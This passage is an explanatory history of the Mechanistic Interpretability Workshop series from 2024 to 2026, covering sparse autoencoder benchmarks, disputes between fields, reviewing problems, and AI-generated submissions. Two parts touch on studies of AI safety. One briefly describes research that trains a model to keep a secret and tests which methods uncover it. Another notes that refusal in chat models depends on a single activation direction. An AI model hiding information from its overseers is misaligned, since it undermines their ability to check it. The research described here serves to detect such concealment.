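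Karvonen and colleagues also introduced a better way to train autoencoders. The usual penalty makes the feature scores too small, so they penalised $\sum_i f_i^p$ and lowered $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features. The results were about as good as those of a rival design that needs 50% more computation. The paper also appeared at NeurIPS 2024.

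*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tested whether language models use the features that autoencoders find, which could not be settled with board games. Its benchmark covers four tasks and five models. In one part, a method has to locate a variable that matters to the task. The researchers then change the variable at that location and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search did best. Like a probe, it learns from examples in which researchers have specified the variable.

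This was the kind of fair comparison that the workshop's organisers had asked for, and sparse autoencoders did badly. They can still be useful, since people often use them to explore a model before they know which variable to look for. But the result weakens the hope that sparsity alone will lead to the units in which a network computes. Mueller and colleagues were more positive about the field as a whole, because the benchmark could distinguish better methods from worse ones. Researchers have since improved on the first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods allowing for non-linear representations were substantially better at locating variables, and that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects improved circuit finding.

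### Other accepted papers

Among the other 88 papers, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the indirect object circuit in Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads. Sparse autoencoders are normally trained only to reproduce a network's activations. Braun and colleagues trained them to preserve the network's final output, so that the autoencoders would favour features that affect what the network does. Kissane and colleagues applied autoencoders to the output of attention layers. Arditi and colleagues reported that, in the chat models they studied, refusing harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in activation space.

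## How was the workshop received, and what followed from it?

At times the workshop's room in Vienna was too full to admit everyone who wanted to attend, according to ML Contests, a website that follows machine learning competitions. Other Saturday workshops were more popular, though, according to numbers in the conference's app. A small room can fill without a large crowd, and the organisers do not seem to have published a headcount.

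The organizers do not seem to have published a retrospective on the workshop's site or on LessWrong. The most substantial criticism came three months later from a panelist and concerned the field more than the workshop.

### A critic from the panel

The critic was Naomi Saphra, who released *Mechanistic?* with Sarah Wiegreffe in October 2024. They attribute the four meanings of "mechanistic" to the split between NLP researchers and the newcomers. The two groups' methods overlapped so much that the word was often a better guide to who had written a paper than to what the paper did. In his 2022 guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and said that the field "feels distinct", partly because of its culture and "research taste".

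NLP researchers had been complaining about this on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that research included direct precedents and better baselines. Such posts show that people were annoyed, but not how often the newcomers repeated old results. Saphra and Wiegreffe's specific examples are better evidence of that. For instance, NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse encodings since 2018, years before the newcomers took up sparse autoencoders.

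Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. By 2024 many NLP researchers were calling their own work mechanistic, and the paper lists grants, prospective students and free pizza among the attractions.

They cite the Vienna workshop on both sides of their argument, as an example of the newcomers' preference for machine learning venues and new workshops over ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP, and as one of the meetings that invited long-standing NLP interpretability researchers to speak. Both points are fair, since the organisers started a new workshop at ICML when interpretability already had a track at ACL, but also put one of their critics on the panel. ACL had some responsibility for the separation too, because its restrictions on posting preprints, which it has since dropped, had put some people off.

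A few later signs suggest that the two groups were mixing. NeurIPS lists Wiegreffe among the organisers of the second workshop, in December 2025, although the workshop's own site does not. Fazl Barez, one of the Vienna organisers, co-wrote *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with Lan, Oozeer and colleagues for ACL's 2026 conference. They call for a standard way to audit experiments, and describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third that found both partly right but impossible to compare because their methods differed. The Vienna organisers had asked which methods of checking an explanation the field should adopt, and two years later the field still had no agreed answer.

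### What the organisers changed

Without a retrospective, the best clues to what the organisers learned are the changes they made afterwards. They did not explain these changes, so the reasons suggested here are inferences.

The organisers recruited reviewers publicly for the second workshop. Nanda asked for volunteers in the workshop's July 2025 newsletter, and the August newsletter repeated the request, this time addressing anyone who had written a paper in the field. The 2024 workshop site had no such appeal, though the organisers may have recruited people elsewhere. At three reviews per paper, a common number, the first workshop's 143 submissions would have needed 429 reviews and the second's 320 would have needed 960. The organisers had probably found, or expected, that their own contacts could not supply enough reviewers.

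For 2026, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also relaxed its rule against papers already accepted at a conference. The change suggests that the organisers now valued gathering the field's best work in one place over reserving space for unpublished research. It also increased competition for poster slots.

They also tried to help people meet sooner, since workshops come at the end of a conference, when little time is left to follow up on conversations. In *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025), Nanda invited researchers going to NeurIPS to join a public list so they could arrange meetings in the days before the workshop. The 2025 site also had a feedback form for attendees, so the organisers may know more about what worked than they have published.

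### San Diego, December 2025

The series skipped ICML in 2025, but a different workshop there, Actionable Interpretability, dealt with whether interpretability research was useful. In *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*, an attendee recalls that someone asked the panel how to interest researchers in other areas, who often did not find interpretability very useful. One panellist answered, rather facetiously, that there was no need to convince anyone to join.

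The second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at NeurIPS in San Diego on 7 December. The organisers later said in a proposal to ICML that more than 600 people attended. The workshop's website lists three keynote speakers: Chris Olah, who had spoken remotely in Vienna; Been Kim of Google DeepMind; and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce. Five of the seven Vienna organisers were still on the committee.

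Two attendees of the NeurIPS 2025 workshop wrote about it soon afterwards. Stevinson (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, reports presenting three papers there. One examined how correlations in the training data arrange overlapping features into circles and clusters, a question close to the one critics had raised about the first-prize paper in Vienna. BorisTheBrave (2025), in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, found only perhaps half a dozen posters on AI safety in the main conference and spent all of Sunday at the workshop. The main talks either dealt with the field's difficulties or proposed a way forward. He found them very interesting, but "not the most uplifting vision".

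Much of the discussion was a response to a recent announcement by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explained that the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse engineer networks. It would now work on safety problems in current models and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the problems researchers care about. To study whether a method can uncover what a model is hiding, for example, a researcher might train a model to keep a known secret and see which methods recover it. The experiment would show if questioning the model works better than examining its activations. The Vienna organisers had requested a similar "fair fight" between methods as one topic in their call for papers, and Nanda's team had now made such comparisons the basis of its research programme.

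*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It cites researchers' progress in finding simpler circuits that match a network's behaviour more rigorously, and argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. This is a reasonable answer to the pragmatists, because a method can do well on a proxy task for reasons that do not carry over to the real problem, and someone who understands the mechanism has a better chance of noticing. But the argument depends on whether researchers can reach that understanding for the models people use. The best-known circuits in GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, had failed the tests in the paper that won third prize in Vienna.

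BorisTheBrave had a stake in this dispute. He had just joined Timaeus, a company whose research uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Speakers twice mentioned this theory as one of the ambitious alternatives. His stake makes his gloomy impression a little more telling, though it is still one person's view of one day.

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that AI safety researchers might eventually turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that people and money could leave with them. Nanda's change of direction partly fits this warning, since his team gave up the field's original ambition but kept studying models. There is no sign that it discouraged newcomers, and the workshop's next call for papers drew two and a half times as many submissions.

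### Seoul, July 2026

The third workshop returned to ICML in 2026, in Seoul. Its organisers told ICML they had designed the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Of the first workshop's seven organisers, only Nanda is among the six listed on the 2026 workshop's site. No attendee seems to have published an account of the day, so it is hard to say whether the debate changed anyone's mind.

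Much more is known about the submissions, because the programme chairs analysed them. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, compared all three editions after a reviewing season in which, despite their expertise, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. These are some of the changes they found:

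| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 |
| Papers with a single author | 9% | 24% |
| Papers whose first author led more than one submission | 6% | 19% |

One person was first author of six papers in 2026. Based on these percentages, single-author papers account for roughly 180 of the 658 additional submissions.

The chairs ran every paper and review through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a piece of text. They divided the text into chunks and calculated the share that scored above 0.75. Pangram assesses only writing style, so its scores do not show whether AI or people did the research. It classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written, which suggests that it seldom flags ordinary writing in this field.

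In 2026, half of all reviews contained at least one flagged chunk, and 17% were flagged throughout. Papers that read as heavily AI-generated were much less likely to be accepted, and over 90% of the spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The review process therefore still did much to separate the two kinds of paper, but AI-written reviews may have been weakening it. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both AI-written and human-written reviews, and the AI-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. Because these reviews were of the same papers, the gap can't be explained by AI-written reviews going to better papers, though the sample is small.

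Before review began, the chairs used software to flag abstracts that seemed AI-generated and references that seemed invented, and one of them checked each flagged paper. They rejected 59, all for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated citations. For the future, they suggest publishing every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names after review, as ICLR does. This would give people more reason to read their papers before submitting them, but it would also hurt honest beginners by making their rejected early work public.

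### How hard was it to get in?

Stella Biderman, another member of the Vienna panel, posted that the 2026 workshop had received about 800 submissions and accepted slightly under 200. She first gave the acceptance rate as under 20%, then corrected it to under 25%. Another poster remembered a figure of 44% from the decision email.

Both figures may be right. ICML gave the workshop roughly 200 places for posters in the room. Arditi and colleagues explain that when a paper was good enough but there was no space for it, they accepted it as a virtual poster. If Biderman counted only the papers with a place in the room, her rate should come out at about

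$$\frac{200}{801} \approx 25\%$$

An overall acceptance rate of 44% would mean about 352 accepted papers, about 150 of them virtual. The chairs do not give the total, so this way of reconciling the figures is a guess. Either rate is lower than Vienna's, which was about 65%.

### Does the field need its own conference?

The figures came up in a public argument over whether mechanistic interpretability should have its own conference. The obvious reason for one is the workshop's growth. Measured between submission deadlines, submissions doubled about every 13 months from 2024 to 2025 and about every six months from 2025 to 2026. Arditi and colleagues note that two more doublings would bring the workshop to around 3,200 submissions, about as many as ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received in 2022. That would take roughly one year at the recent pace or two at the earlier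 one. A workshop also depends on its host for space, and in Seoul this seems to have kept many papers that met the chairs' standard from being presented there.

However, the number of submissions probably exaggerates the need for a separate conference. Some of the growth came from papers that their supposed authors may hardly have read, and some may have come from the new rule that admitted papers already accepted by ICML. A separate conference would have more room for posters but would need just as many competent reviewers, who already seem scarce. It would also take the field out of the large conferences where other machine learning researchers might come across it, which was part of the reason for going to ICML. Saphra and Wiegreffe's complaint about researchers who prefer to found new venues would apply to it even more strongly.

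Interpretability researchers have also been creating smaller meetings. On the day of the San Diego workshop, NeurIPS also hosted one on "cognitive interpretability", which borrows from cognitive science to study the processes between a model's behaviour and its mechanisms. NEMI, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, scheduled its third meeting for August 2026 at Boston University. It does not depend on a large conference for space, but it mainly serves researchers from one region. A commenter on the chairs' analysis proposed separate venues for AI safety research done with heavy AI assistance, so that researchers would not have to submit it to the existing ones.
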